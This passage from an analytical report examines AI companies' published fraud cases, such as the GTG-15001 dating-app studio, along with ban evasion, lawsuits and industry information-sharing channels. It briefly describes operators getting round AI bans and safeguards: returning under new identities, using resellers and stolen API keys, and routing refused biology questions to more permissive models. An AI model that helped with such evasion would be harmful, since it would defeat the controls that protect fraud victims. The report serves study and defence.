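| GTG-15001 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not fully stated; most traffic came through resellers | China, no confidence stated | Claude and at least two others | Domains, a network address, app packages and brands | No |

None of the write-ups names a person or a real company behind the fraud. A provider may fear being sued, or the police may have asked it to stay quiet. It also risks naming a captive worker. Anthropic disclosed more about a hacking case in the same September report, publishing the online aliases of a French-speaking data thief and the address of the card shop this person ran under a fake police brand.

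The missing explanations of what linked the accounts matter more for judging the evidence. A reader told only that the Poipet network was "coordinated" has to trust OpenAI's judgement. If OpenAI had written that 40 accounts in the network shared a payment card, the reader could estimate how strong that link was. But publishing such links would help scammers avoid leaving them.

Cambodia appears in all five of OpenAI's write-ups. This fits a great deal of other reporting on scam compounds, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI cites that same public reporting to support its account in "Date Bait", "False Witness" and the Poipet case. If investigators rely on earlier reports to decide where an ambiguous network is, their findings aren't independent evidence that those reports were right. The "Date Bait" users who described themselves as scam workers in Cambodia are better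 evidence.

The order of publication shows when the companies found and chose to describe each method, which may be long after fraudsters started using it. The cases therefore don't establish that fraudsters moved from translating by hand in 2025 to running thousands of personas with Claude in 2026. Those two examples come from different kinds of operation, since "Wrong Number" was a job scam and GTG-15001 was a software company selling coins. A compound in Poipet was still using ChatGPT for translation in 2026, and the Telegram bot was already selling several models to scammers in 2025.

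### Why these cases and not others?

Anthropic says at the start of its September report that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The report is therefore unlikely to include someone who used Claude only to correct the English in one fake invoice. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) also explained in *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026) that the report shows how far misuse has spread into new areas but can't show how common it is among Claude's users.

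Companies can publish only the cases they have found, and each way of finding them favours certain frauds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources of leads as detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. A scam that texts thousands of strangers may reach an investigator's own phone, as happened at OpenAI at least twice, while a scammer who spends six months on one victim will not. Groups that reveal details about themselves to ChatGPT, for example by complaining about their dormitories, are also easier to find than groups that use it only to translate.

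Counts of published cases can be misleading about how many fraudsters use each provider. In an invented example, Provider A has 1,000 fraud groups among its customers, finds 20 of them and writes about two. Provider B has 50 groups, also finds 20 and writes about five. Provider B has a twentieth as many fraud groups and finds 40% of them, compared with 2% for Provider A, but the published cases make it look two and a half times as popular with fraudsters.

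The companies also have commercial and political interests in what they publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains no fraud cases. It describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns, one against American data centres and the other linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. The report presents data centres as "a foundation of US technological leadership", which also supports OpenAI's case for building them. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that hardly anyone had engaged with the posts. But readers who know the threats only from such reports will see them from the company's point of view.

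### Numbers that came from the scammers

OpenAI usually warns that its evidence of losses comes from the scammers' own messages, as it did with the daily takings in "Date Bait". In "False Witness" and the Poipet case, the messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses either.

These messages could overstate or understate the money taken. A worker who faces a beating for missing a quota has a strong reason to exaggerate what he has brought in, and the "kill" values in the "Date Bait" status reports were hoped-for amounts rather than recorded payments. But the provider sees only what somebody typed or pasted into its model. It would miss a victim who paid after a phone call, or one targeted by a worker who could write good Indonesian without help.

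The "Date Bait" case is less cautious in its opening than in its section on impact. It begins by describing a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the impact section refers only to "targets" with whom the scammers may have been interacting, and many targets never pay. A news report that quoted the opening sentence would make the evidence sound much firmer than it was.

The write-up also seems to contain an arithmetic error. It shows a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a victim and converts this to $12,000. A dollar was worth 16,000 to 17,000 rupiah in early 2026, so the demand was for about $1,200. Readers can check this conversion using published exchange rates, but the companies' other figures are harder to check because the companies publish no raw data.

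GTG-15001 has no loss figure. Anthropic counted people who talked to the personas, but it couldn't directly tell how many bought coins. The studio would have taken $5,000 if 1% of the 25,000 people it counted spent $20 each, or $1 million if 20% spent $200 each. Anthropic also didn't explain how it told one user from another. If it relied on the apps' own user IDs, someone who joined three of the apps could count as three people.

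OpenAI rates propaganda campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign has spread among real people. The scale is crude, but by using it the company has to report when a campaign has failed. The fraud write-ups have no comparable scale. A simple one might separate scams that nobody is known to have answered from those with confirmed payments or police complaints. Most of these cases would then rank lower than readers would expect from the headlines.

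### What can outsiders check?

"Wrong Number" has some of the best outside evidence. OpenAI named two of the fake employers, Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, and linked to outside complaints about them, including a Spanish-language warning about Hyesung and entries in the scam tracker of the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Some people had asked the companies for refunds, and others had defended the companies on social media, apparently sincerely. So there is evidence independent of OpenAI that these schemes existed and that people paid, but only OpenAI's records connect the schemes to ChatGPT, to Chinese-speaking users or to each other.

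The FBI's public warning about fake law firms in August 2025 supports "False Witness" in a similar way. It came six months before OpenAI's report and describes the same kind of scam, aimed particularly at elderly people desperate to recover lost savings. At least one law firm that the scammers impersonated also issued an alert. But OpenAI didn't publish the names or web addresses readers would need to confirm that one operator ran both the banned accounts and the scams the FBI described. Several groups could be running fake law firms, since people who have been defrauded once are an obvious target.

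OpenAI's investigators also received some of the scammers' texts and WhatsApp messages. These are better evidence than generated text alone, because they prove that the scammers used what they generated. The evidence still comes from OpenAI, though a mobile network could in principle confirm who sent the messages.

Anyone with Telegram could access the romance-scam bot while it was running, and Anthropic published its handle. An outsider could have seen what the bot offered and that it was advertised as using Claude. That claim alone is weak evidence, because sellers of criminal AI tools often lie about their models. Anthropic didn't say what in its records confirmed it.

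GTG-15001 gives outsiders the most evidence to check. Anthropic listed several of the studio's domains, including a marketing site and the web app for gig workers, along with a proxy address in the United States, a server on Google Cloud, two app packages and ten of the app brands. Even without inside knowledge, a reader can see that some of these details support one another. The server's address contains the name of one of the domains, and one package name ends in "nalo", which is also one of the brands. An investigator could check the rest using the methods for linking scam sites, by comparing certificates and registration records, or by finding old copies of the apps and searching their code for shared servers.

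The brand names call for more caution because HAVEN and LUMA are ordinary words that honest developers also use. A dating app with one of those names could easily have nothing to do with the studio. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and the details of how the apps evaded review but did not publish them, so those two companies can check far more than the public can.

Even if all these indicators matched, they would show only that one operator ran the apps, not that three-quarters of the profiles were artificial or that Claude wrote their messages. The resellers' records could show whether Claude did. The other AI companies whose models the studio used could at least confirm that the studio was their customer and say what it asked for.

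Press coverage has added little independent confirmation. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) on 11 September, warned that the findings came from Anthropic alone and that no third party had yet verified them. It also cautioned that nobody had named the studio or reported how much money anyone had lost. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) covered the case in October and credited the discovery to Anthropic.

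*Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (2026), by the Utah broadcaster KSL, reported the case alongside an interview with the head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office and a 38% rise in romance-scam losses the year before. That rise covers all romance scams, with or without AI, and predates the two weeks Anthropic studied, so it can't confirm anything about GTG-15001.

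Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists GTG-15001 with 36 other labels from Anthropic's September report. The listing helps researchers refer to the same case, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's account either, because it only repeats what Anthropic published.

### The critics and their answer

The AI company threat report that drew the sharpest public criticism was about espionage rather than fraud. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that had used Claude to carry out much of its hacking. Security researchers objected to the report's claims and its lack of usable evidence for outsiders.

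The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity a month earlier. Volexity's report also described suspected Chinese attackers using AI, but it included indicators and details of their techniques. The security specialist Daniel Card complained that most organisations still fail at basics such as decent passwords, so attackers can beat them with simple scripts and have little need for AI. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quoted another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Other researchers doubted that AI agents could complete long tasks without human help.

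The doubt that agents could do this no longer holds, because they now routinely do. Beaumont's point is still fair for fraud, since most of the scams OpenAI disrupted in 2025 fitted AI into existing methods. The complaint about missing indicators matters most for fraud, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. A bank can block a wallet address whether or not AI wrote the message that contained it.

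Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues that critics hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the standards of the best security firms, though neither is a security firm, and that both deserve some credit for disclosure even if some of their motives are self-serving. It also predicts that their openness will put pressure on other providers. This is a reasonable argument for publishing imperfect reports, since outsiders would otherwise have nothing to criticise, but it doesn't make the unexplained claims in those reports any better supported.

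Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addressed the complaint. Its list of indicators for GTG-15001 is longer than any in OpenAI's fraud write-ups, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its cases are unusual. OpenAI's warnings about unverified losses also partly address the complaint. Neither company has let an outside reviewer compare a published fraud case with the underlying records and report the result. Such a review would answer the critics without showing scammers how the company finds them.

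### How common is AI-enabled fraud?

These cases show that fraud groups in several countries have used commercial models, and that one operator can run thousands of artificial personas at once. They don't establish what share of scams use AI, because that requires knowing how many scams don't, and a provider sees only its own customers. They also provide no evidence about privately run open-weight models.

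OpenAI's one figure for all of ChatGPT is an estimate that people use it up to three times as often to identify scams as to commit them. In October 2025, OpenAI put the number of scam checks at millions a month. If the number was 3 million, the estimate implies that people used ChatGPT to commit scams at least a million times a month. The published write-ups can therefore cover only a tiny part of the scam use OpenAI believes was happening.

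The figure is too imprecise to support much more than that. OpenAI didn't publish its method or define a "use", which could be one message or a whole conversation. The count also leaves out scam uses that OpenAI failed to recognise. Automation would distort any such total too. GTG-15001 generated messages at a rate of about 5 million a month, so one dating-app studio could outweigh many workers who each ask for a few translations a day.

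A provider could better estimate how often conversations support scams by reviewing a random sample. If trained reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found five that supported a scam, the true rate would probably be between about 2 and 12 in every 10,000. Reviewers would still miss scams whose conversations look innocent, as GTG-15001's did.

Starting from victims' complaints would avoid that problem. Police could take a random sample of fraud complaints in which the victim had saved the messages, and ask each large provider to search its models' outputs for the text. The matches would give an estimate of the share of all reported scams that used these models, which a collection of notable cases can't provide. The estimate would be a minimum, because scammers reword messages, providers delete records, and private models leave no records to search.

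## Do banned operators come back, and does tracing ever reach them?

Most of the fraud cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published end with a ban. A ban removes an operator's access to one company's models, at least for a while. The operator still has the same staff, scripts and bank accounts, and a good reason to look for another way to get access.

### How quickly they return

The fastest documented return after a ban involved a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, not a fraud campaign. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. Anthropic reports that the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions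 Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models.

A well-funded organisation may keep replacement accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Few fraud groups have Alibaba's budget, but they can buy accounts from the same kinds of supplier.

The evidence on fraud itself is less precise. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that scam centres "very often" try to restart after being disrupted, with some changes to their behaviour. It didn't say how many succeed or how long they take.

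OpenAI has given more detail about propaganda groups. It first exposed "Stop News", the Russian operation that used ChatGPT for video scripts, in October 2024. A year later it reported banning new accounts that were trying to continue the work. In the meantime, the group had made far fewer images with ChatGPT, and by January 2025 its AI-generated newsreader was appearing on TikTok.

OpenAI banned another group in 2024 under the name "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used its models, and OpenAI recognised the same actor from the details Anthropic published. The group may have switched providers because of the ban, or it may have been using both companies' models all along. An operator that already uses several providers, as the dating-app studio GTG-15001 did, can keep using the others after one bans it.

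A provider can count only the returns it recognises, so its count is a minimum and probably over-represents people with distinctive habits. If a banned scammer comes back with a new card, device and kind of scam, the provider may record a new operator. If a scammer disappears from its logs, the provider can't easily tell whether he has given up, moved to a competitor or come back unnoticed.

Some operators move to a model that no provider can switch off. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the design help without stopping the system. A fraud group could build a chatbot with a commercial model's help and then run it on an open-weight model.

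### Where resellers break the trail

When a fraud group buys access through a reseller, the provider's evidence usually ends at the reseller's account. Even the reseller may know the customer only by a Telegram handle and a crypto payment.

Anthropic found that fraudulent resellers increasingly use API keys and log-ins stolen from legitimate customers. If an investigator traces a romance scam to a dental clinic's API key, the clinic is therefore probably a victim of theft rather than the scam's operator.

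A reseller may also cheat its customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Claude log-ins and sold them to other resellers. If a scammer bought this service, Anthropic would have no record of the messages he sent through it, and his stolen Claude account might contain someone else's messages.

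Anthropic found that some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data, and that the Chinese company SenseTime had used transcripts bought from such vendors. A scammer's prompts could therefore survive in a training dataset and provide evidence that is otherwise missing. But an investigator would have to identify the reseller that handled them and then get a copy from a business with strong reasons to refuse.

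An invented example shows why providers act against a whole reseller network. A reseller has 1,000 accounts and spreads every customer's requests across all of them. If the provider bans only the 50 accounts where it found a fraud group's messages, the group's next request goes through one of the other 950, and the group may not notice. If the provider bans all 1,000 together, the group loses access, at least until the reseller rebuilds. The students and programmers who used the same service also lose access, and some of them may have thought it was legitimate.

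Anthropic says it often catches accounts like GTG-15001's through its general enforcement against resale networks. A provider can therefore cut off a fraud group without knowing the group was there. This protects some victims but produces no case file for the police. The banned biology platform was a reseller, so action against a whole network doesn't always last either.

### From a cluster of accounts to a person

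Providers' records can come close to identifying an individual. Anthropic connected one of the Iranian propaganda operations to a director-level official by combining account data with public sources. It also found that two members of a Chinese hacking group were computing students at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic reported no arrests in either case. The governments most interested in arresting these people can't make arrests in Iran or China.

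In American courts, a company can sue operators it hasn't identified as "John Doe" defendants and fill in their names later. Meanwhile, it can ask the court for orders to seize websites or obtain records.

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that broke into AI services using customers' stolen credentials and resold the access. The buyers used it mainly to make sexual images of celebrities, so this wasn't a fraud case in the usual sense. Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in late July 2024, according to TechTarget, and sued ten John Does in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court let the company seize a website the network depended on, and that members began guessing who the John Does were after the court unsealed the filings in January. An anonymous poster connected the alias "Fiz" to a LinkedIn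 profile, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to police in several countries. The keys belonged to Microsoft's own AI service, so AI records probably helped start the case. Microsoft didn't explain in its announcement how it matched each alias to a name, and the gossip after the seizure may have helped as much as any log.

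Google has sued the makers of phishing kits, which are packages of fake web pages and software for stealing passwords or card numbers. In November 2025 it sued 25 John Does over a kit called Lighthouse, which it claimed had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google didn't know who the defendants were, and according to The American Bazaar (2025), its filing gave only the Telegram handles that some of them used for business.

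A month later Google sued over another kit, Darcula. According to the complaint, as reported by Insurance Journal (2025), the group behind it had stolen nearly 900,000 card numbers in seven months, about 40,000 of them from Americans. This time Google could name an alleged leader, and it accused two dozen other people, according to SC Media's *Google hits Darcula cybercrime operation with lawsuit*.

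The lawsuit closest to this report's subject is the one Google filed in June 2026 against the makers of a phishing kit called Outsider. Security Boulevard's *Google Sues Chinese Threat Group Using Gemini AI in Phishing Scams* (2026) calls it Google's first lawsuit against a group for using its AI. The kit came with nearly 300 templates, and Google had detected more than 1.5 million web addresses linked to it between November and April, as Brittain reports in *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*. According to the court filing, members urged each other to have Gemini write code for phishing pages, which they then loaded into the kit (The Next Web, *Google sues Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to build phishing sites*). The group also posted instructions in its Telegram channels for using Gemini. Anyone who had joined those channels could have collected that evidence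 without access to Gemini's records, though Google may have searched those too. The defendants were still anonymous when Google filed.

A New York judgment is hard to enforce against someone in China. Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, supported the Outsider suit but wasn't sure it would have any effect. The suit probably has the best chance against things an American court can reach, such as domain names and servers. Google also worked with three American phone carriers to block the group's texts and coordinated with the FBI. Even a complete victory over a kit's makers would leave their customers, who run the scams, free to buy another kit.

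Prosecutors have reached people higher up in scam businesses by tracing money. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Prosecutors cited records of the compounds' profits that they said Chen had kept. Prince Group denied the allegations. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. Financial records lead to an owner more directly than chatbot logs do, because an owner can collect profits for years without using a chatbot.

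### The March 2026 arrests in Thailand

The Royal Thai Police and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have run two joint operations against scam centres. In the December 2025 pilot, Meta removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups, and the authorities issued six arrest warrants. In March 2026, Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts and Thai police arrested 21 people.

Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* reports that Meta shared data about suspicious activity on its platforms, and that Britain, Japan, Singapore and others had joined the group of participating countries. Neither Axios nor ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions records from an AI provider or explains what the 21 people did. Arresting a manager would hurt a scam centre much more than arresting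 a worker who answered messages, and the worker might be a trafficking victim.

In March, Meta closed about 7,000 accounts for each of the 21 people arrested, or roughly 150,000 in total. The arrests were more unusual than the closures. Meta closed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, or about 30,000 a day, so the March total is about five days' worth.

### What would count as success?

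Account closures are the easiest result to count but perhaps the least informative. If a company closes twice as many accounts as last year, it may have become better at finding scammers, or scammers may have opened twice as many accounts.

The share of time an operator spends without access is a more useful measure. If an operator keeps access for L days before each ban and needs R days to get it back, that share is R / (L + R).

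| Days of access before each ban | Days needed to return | Bans a year | Share of time without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 11 | 6% |
| 3 | 2 | 73 | 40% |
| 30 | 20 | 7 | 40% |

If a provider recognises returning operators within three days instead of 30, the share of time they lose rises from 6% to 40%. Delaying their return to 20 days achieves the same with only seven bans a year, so a provider that reports fewer bans may be doing just as well. Anthropic tries to recognise returning operators sooner by using detection rules based on their habits. Identity checks and action against resellers should make it take longer to return.

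Losing access also has to cost the operator money, and the amount depends more on how long the work stops than on the price of a new account. The Thai survivor who had to bring in $9,500 a day would have needed about $500 an hour over a 19-hour shift. A ban that stopped all of that worker's scams for an hour would cost the compound roughly that much, but the loss would be only about $8 if the worker pasted the same message into another company's chatbot a minute later.

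Victims' losses matter most, but they are the hardest to connect to a ban. The FBI's annual totals can't show a ban's effect because they also vary with crypto prices, new payment rules and people's willingness to report scams. A better test would use wallets that investigators had already tied to particular operators. Researchers could compare payments in the weeks before and after a ban with payments to similar operators who weren't banned. Operators who change wallets often would be hard to include, and a fall in payments to an old wallet might only mean that the money had moved to a new one.

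### Evidence from another online crime

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns well in the market for "booters", websites that charge a small fee to knock someone else's site offline by flooding it with traffic. Outsiders can count the traces these attacks leave, so researchers can reliably measure harm before and after a police operation.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data and found that attacks fell briefly after individual booters were shut down, while well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. A broader FBI-led operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

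*Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), studied a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, after a median of one day. All those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. The campaign almost completely failed if measured by time until return, but the returning sites had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors. The first wave also cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, though this effect faded within about six weeks, and the second wave had little effect. Some booter owners left the business.

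Booters, like phishing-kit sellers and AI resellers, need customers to find them, whereas a scam compound has its own staff and goes looking for victims. The studies therefore suggest that taking down a supplier can hurt it even if it reopens the next day. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a provider bans one fraud group's accounts.

### Do bans only move operators elsewhere?

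Most banned operators probably come back, because they have other tools to switch to. Several companies sell models that can translate a romance scammer's love letter, and a private copy of an open-weight model can do it too. Phishing kits also have competitors. Google's count of Outsider's web addresses starts in November 2025, the month Google sued over Lighthouse. Some of Lighthouse's customers may have switched to Outsider, but we can't tell from the dates alone, since Google may have only started counting then.

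Some operators have ended up with something worse, which supports the view that repeated disruption hinders them. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities, switched from Claude Fable to a less protected Claude model and a competitor's model after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Safeguards also kept a bird-flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave only limited help. After OpenAI and Meta exposed Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically". The operation's main X account had only 172 followers by August 2025, though it may never have had many.

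These examples apply only partly to fraud. Moving to a weaker model sets a virologist back a lot but barely affects a scammer who wants a polite message in Japanese, because older and smaller models can write one. Bans should be more disruptive where a scam depends on a model's particular strengths, as GTG-15001 did when it ran thousands of personas at once, or where the operator has built software around one provider's service.

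Closing the channels that victims use seems likely to hurt an ordinary scam more than closing the scammers' AI accounts. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run from Cambodia, the scammers had to explain the ban to their targets, some of whom may well have become suspicious. A ban on the same scammers' ChatGPT accounts would have interrupted their work without the targets noticing.

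## What can companies tell each other about fraud, and what stops them?

An AI provider that finds a fraud group in its records can close the group's AI accounts, but it can't shut down the group's WhatsApp chats, take down its website or freeze its wallet. Other companies can do these things if somebody tells them what to look for.

### Tips between investigators

The simplest channel is a message from one company's investigators to another's. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have described three cases in which they worked together. In one, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were translating short comments between Urdu and English for a fake-review job scam. OpenAI (2025) first published this case in February of that year. A lead from WhatsApp also started the investigation of the Poipet network, and OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies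 and the authorities.

The third case shows why two companies can do more against a scam than one. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (August 2025) describes a Cambodian scam centre that offered payments for fake likes and ran a scooter-rental scheme, so this was probably the operation OpenAI had called "Wrong Number". OpenAI could see the scammers composing the first text message, and WhatsApp could see the accounts that received the replies. Meta doesn't mention any help from Telegram, TikTok or a crypto exchange, which would have had the rest of the evidence.

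Meta also announced that WhatsApp had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. The BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* treats the Cambodian centre as one case among many. Neither company has disclosed how many of the 6.8 million bans came from their joint work or what any of the tips contained. A tip could be anything from one phone number to a file on a whole compound.

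Tips work well when an investigator already knows whom to call, but they depend on personal trust and leave out any company that nobody thought to contact. Meta has built more regular arrangements for some partners. According to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), the company used its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, set up to receive reports from banks, to remove more than 15,000 accounts, pages and other items that posed as Japanese women looking for relationships. It also worked with the Nigerian police and Britain's National Crime Agency against a scam centre in Agbor, southern Nigeria, where police arrested seven suspects.

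An older Meta system, ThreatExchange, lets companies swap more than 80 types of indicator, including web addresses, pieces of text and digital fingerprints of images. Members can post to everyone, but Meta's *Get Started with ThreatExchange* says that most sharing happens in invitation-only groups.

### The Global Signal Exchange

The Global Signal Exchange pools indicators from many organisations, so a company can search what the others have reported without knowing which of them to ask. It is a British non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs, a research company. Google is its founding partner, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance helped launch it. The exchange grew out of a database kept by the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that studies the internet's domain name system.

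*The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud* (Storey and Zebarjadi, 2024) reports that Google shared more than 100,000 web addresses of bad merchants from its shopping service during the exchange's pilot and received a million signals from others. The exchange held about 40 million signals at that time. Identity Week put the total at more than 320 million signals from 32 data providers in July 2025, when Microsoft and Meta joined, and the marketing news site PPC Land put it at 1.2 billion in June 2026. Singapore's government technology agency is also a member.

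A signal is usually a small technical fact. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *The Global Signal Exchange* describes an initial focus on web addresses, IP addresses, and reports of scams and phishing. SecurityBrief UK reports that XConnect, which holds data on phone numbers, agreed in September 2026 to add information about numbers and telecoms traffic to the exchange. According to Oxford Information Labs' *About the Global Signal Exchange*, members can share with one chosen partner, anonymously, or with the whole pool. None of these descriptions mentions prompts or model outputs.

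The Exchange's billion signals represent fewer than a billion scams, because one scam can produce hundreds of web addresses and several members can report the same one. Many of the sites behind those addresses will also be long gone. The best public evidence of the Exchange's value is a case that began with 91 indicators. Britain's National Crime Agency submitted 87 email addresses and four web addresses, and Google's staff used them to find a cluster of Gmail accounts run by a criminal network in West Africa. African Wireless Communications' *Global Signal Exchange enables large scale criminal referral in West Africa* (2026) reports that this led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts, or roughly 550 for each indicator, and more than 5,000 fake websites, many or all of them copies of banks' sites.

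Most of that increase happened inside Google. The 91 indicators were useful because Google could look up each address in its own records and see what other accounts the same people had opened. An AI provider could do the same with a scammer's email address if the scammer had used it to sign up. The figures come from the Exchange's own case study, and the description of it doesn't say how many of the 50,000 accounts, if any, belonged to innocent people.

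### What the Industry Accord commits its members to

Eleven companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud on 16 March 2026, at a United Nations fraud summit in Vienna. The signatories were Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Nathaniel Gleicher, who leads Meta's counter-fraud work, said that companies had previously shared information during particular investigations and that the Accord would allow regular exchanges (iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026)).

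The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) is voluntary. It commits signatories to "collective efforts to share best practices and other information", as far as the law permits, through bodies "like" the Global Signal Exchange. A company could meet that commitment by giving a talk at a conference, because the text sets no minimum amount of data, no deadline and no penalty for sharing nothing. Some of the coverage describes a firmer commitment. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that the companies "will feed into and draw from" the Exchange.

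Other commitments are easier for outsiders to check. Signatories must ban scams in their terms of use, give users a clear way to report them, and provide or adopt a process for police and trusted government partners to report suspected scams. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) promises guides on sharing data and referring cases to the police. The guides could be more useful than the Accord, since small companies often don't know what they may lawfully share.

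Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the five signatories that develop large AI models. Anthropic, xAI, Apple and TikTok were not among the first 11 signatories, and no AI developer is known to have joined since. OpenAI had joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025, which gave it a part in the Alliance's research and advisory board, but this doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI sends data to the Exchange. SecurityBrief US's *Global Signal Exchange unveils upgraded fraud platform* (June 2026) named Google, Meta and Microsoft as members of the Exchange but didn't give a full list.

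### The AI companies' own agreement

The large AI developers have their own private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Its members are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not part of the Accord. All six signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information to share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society. The announcement's examples are chemical and biological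 weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The brief calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow". The Forum reasons that a short list of serious risks brings together the specialists who work on them and spares everyone else irrelevant information.

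Ordinary fraud mostly doesn't qualify. Suppose the operator of Alder Gold, an invented bullion dealer, opens an account, pays for it and asks for a sales pitch. He hasn't found a flaw in the model or broken into anything, and writing a pitch isn't a capability that threatens society. If he used a new jailbreak to get the pitch, the jailbreak would qualify, and the theft of an API key would probably qualify as unauthorised access. In either case, companies would naturally share the attack on the model rather than the wallet and domain that could protect Alder Gold's customers.

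Some knowledge about fraud may have passed through the Forum anyway. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat reports, some of which covered scams. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and planned a trial with AI companies outside the Forum, but it didn't mention fraud.

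The members' use of the Forum against model copying suggests that the categories can be read broadly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have been sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to train rival models on their models' outputs. Copiers often use large pools of disguised accounts and resellers, as Anthropic found with the accounts it attributed to Alibaba. If opening accounts under false identities to copy a model counts as unauthorised access, opening them to get around a ban for scamming presumably does too.

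The difference probably arises because copying takes business from the AI companies themselves, and American officials treat it as a security problem, while a romance scam takes money from its victim. But the two efforts overlap because copiers and fraud groups can buy access from the same resellers. If Anthropic warned OpenAI about a reseller network that served a copier, and OpenAI blocked it, any fraud groups buying from that network would lose access too.

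| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Does it cover ordinary fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tips | Any two companies, such as WhatsApp and OpenAI | Leads on particular accounts or scams; contents unpublished | Yes |
| Global Signal Exchange | Approved companies and public bodies | Mainly web addresses and IP addresses, with phone data being added | Yes |
| Industry Accord | 11 first signatories, five of them AI developers | Whatever each signatory chooses to share | Yes |
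| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Flaws in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Mostly no |

### American limits on disclosing messages

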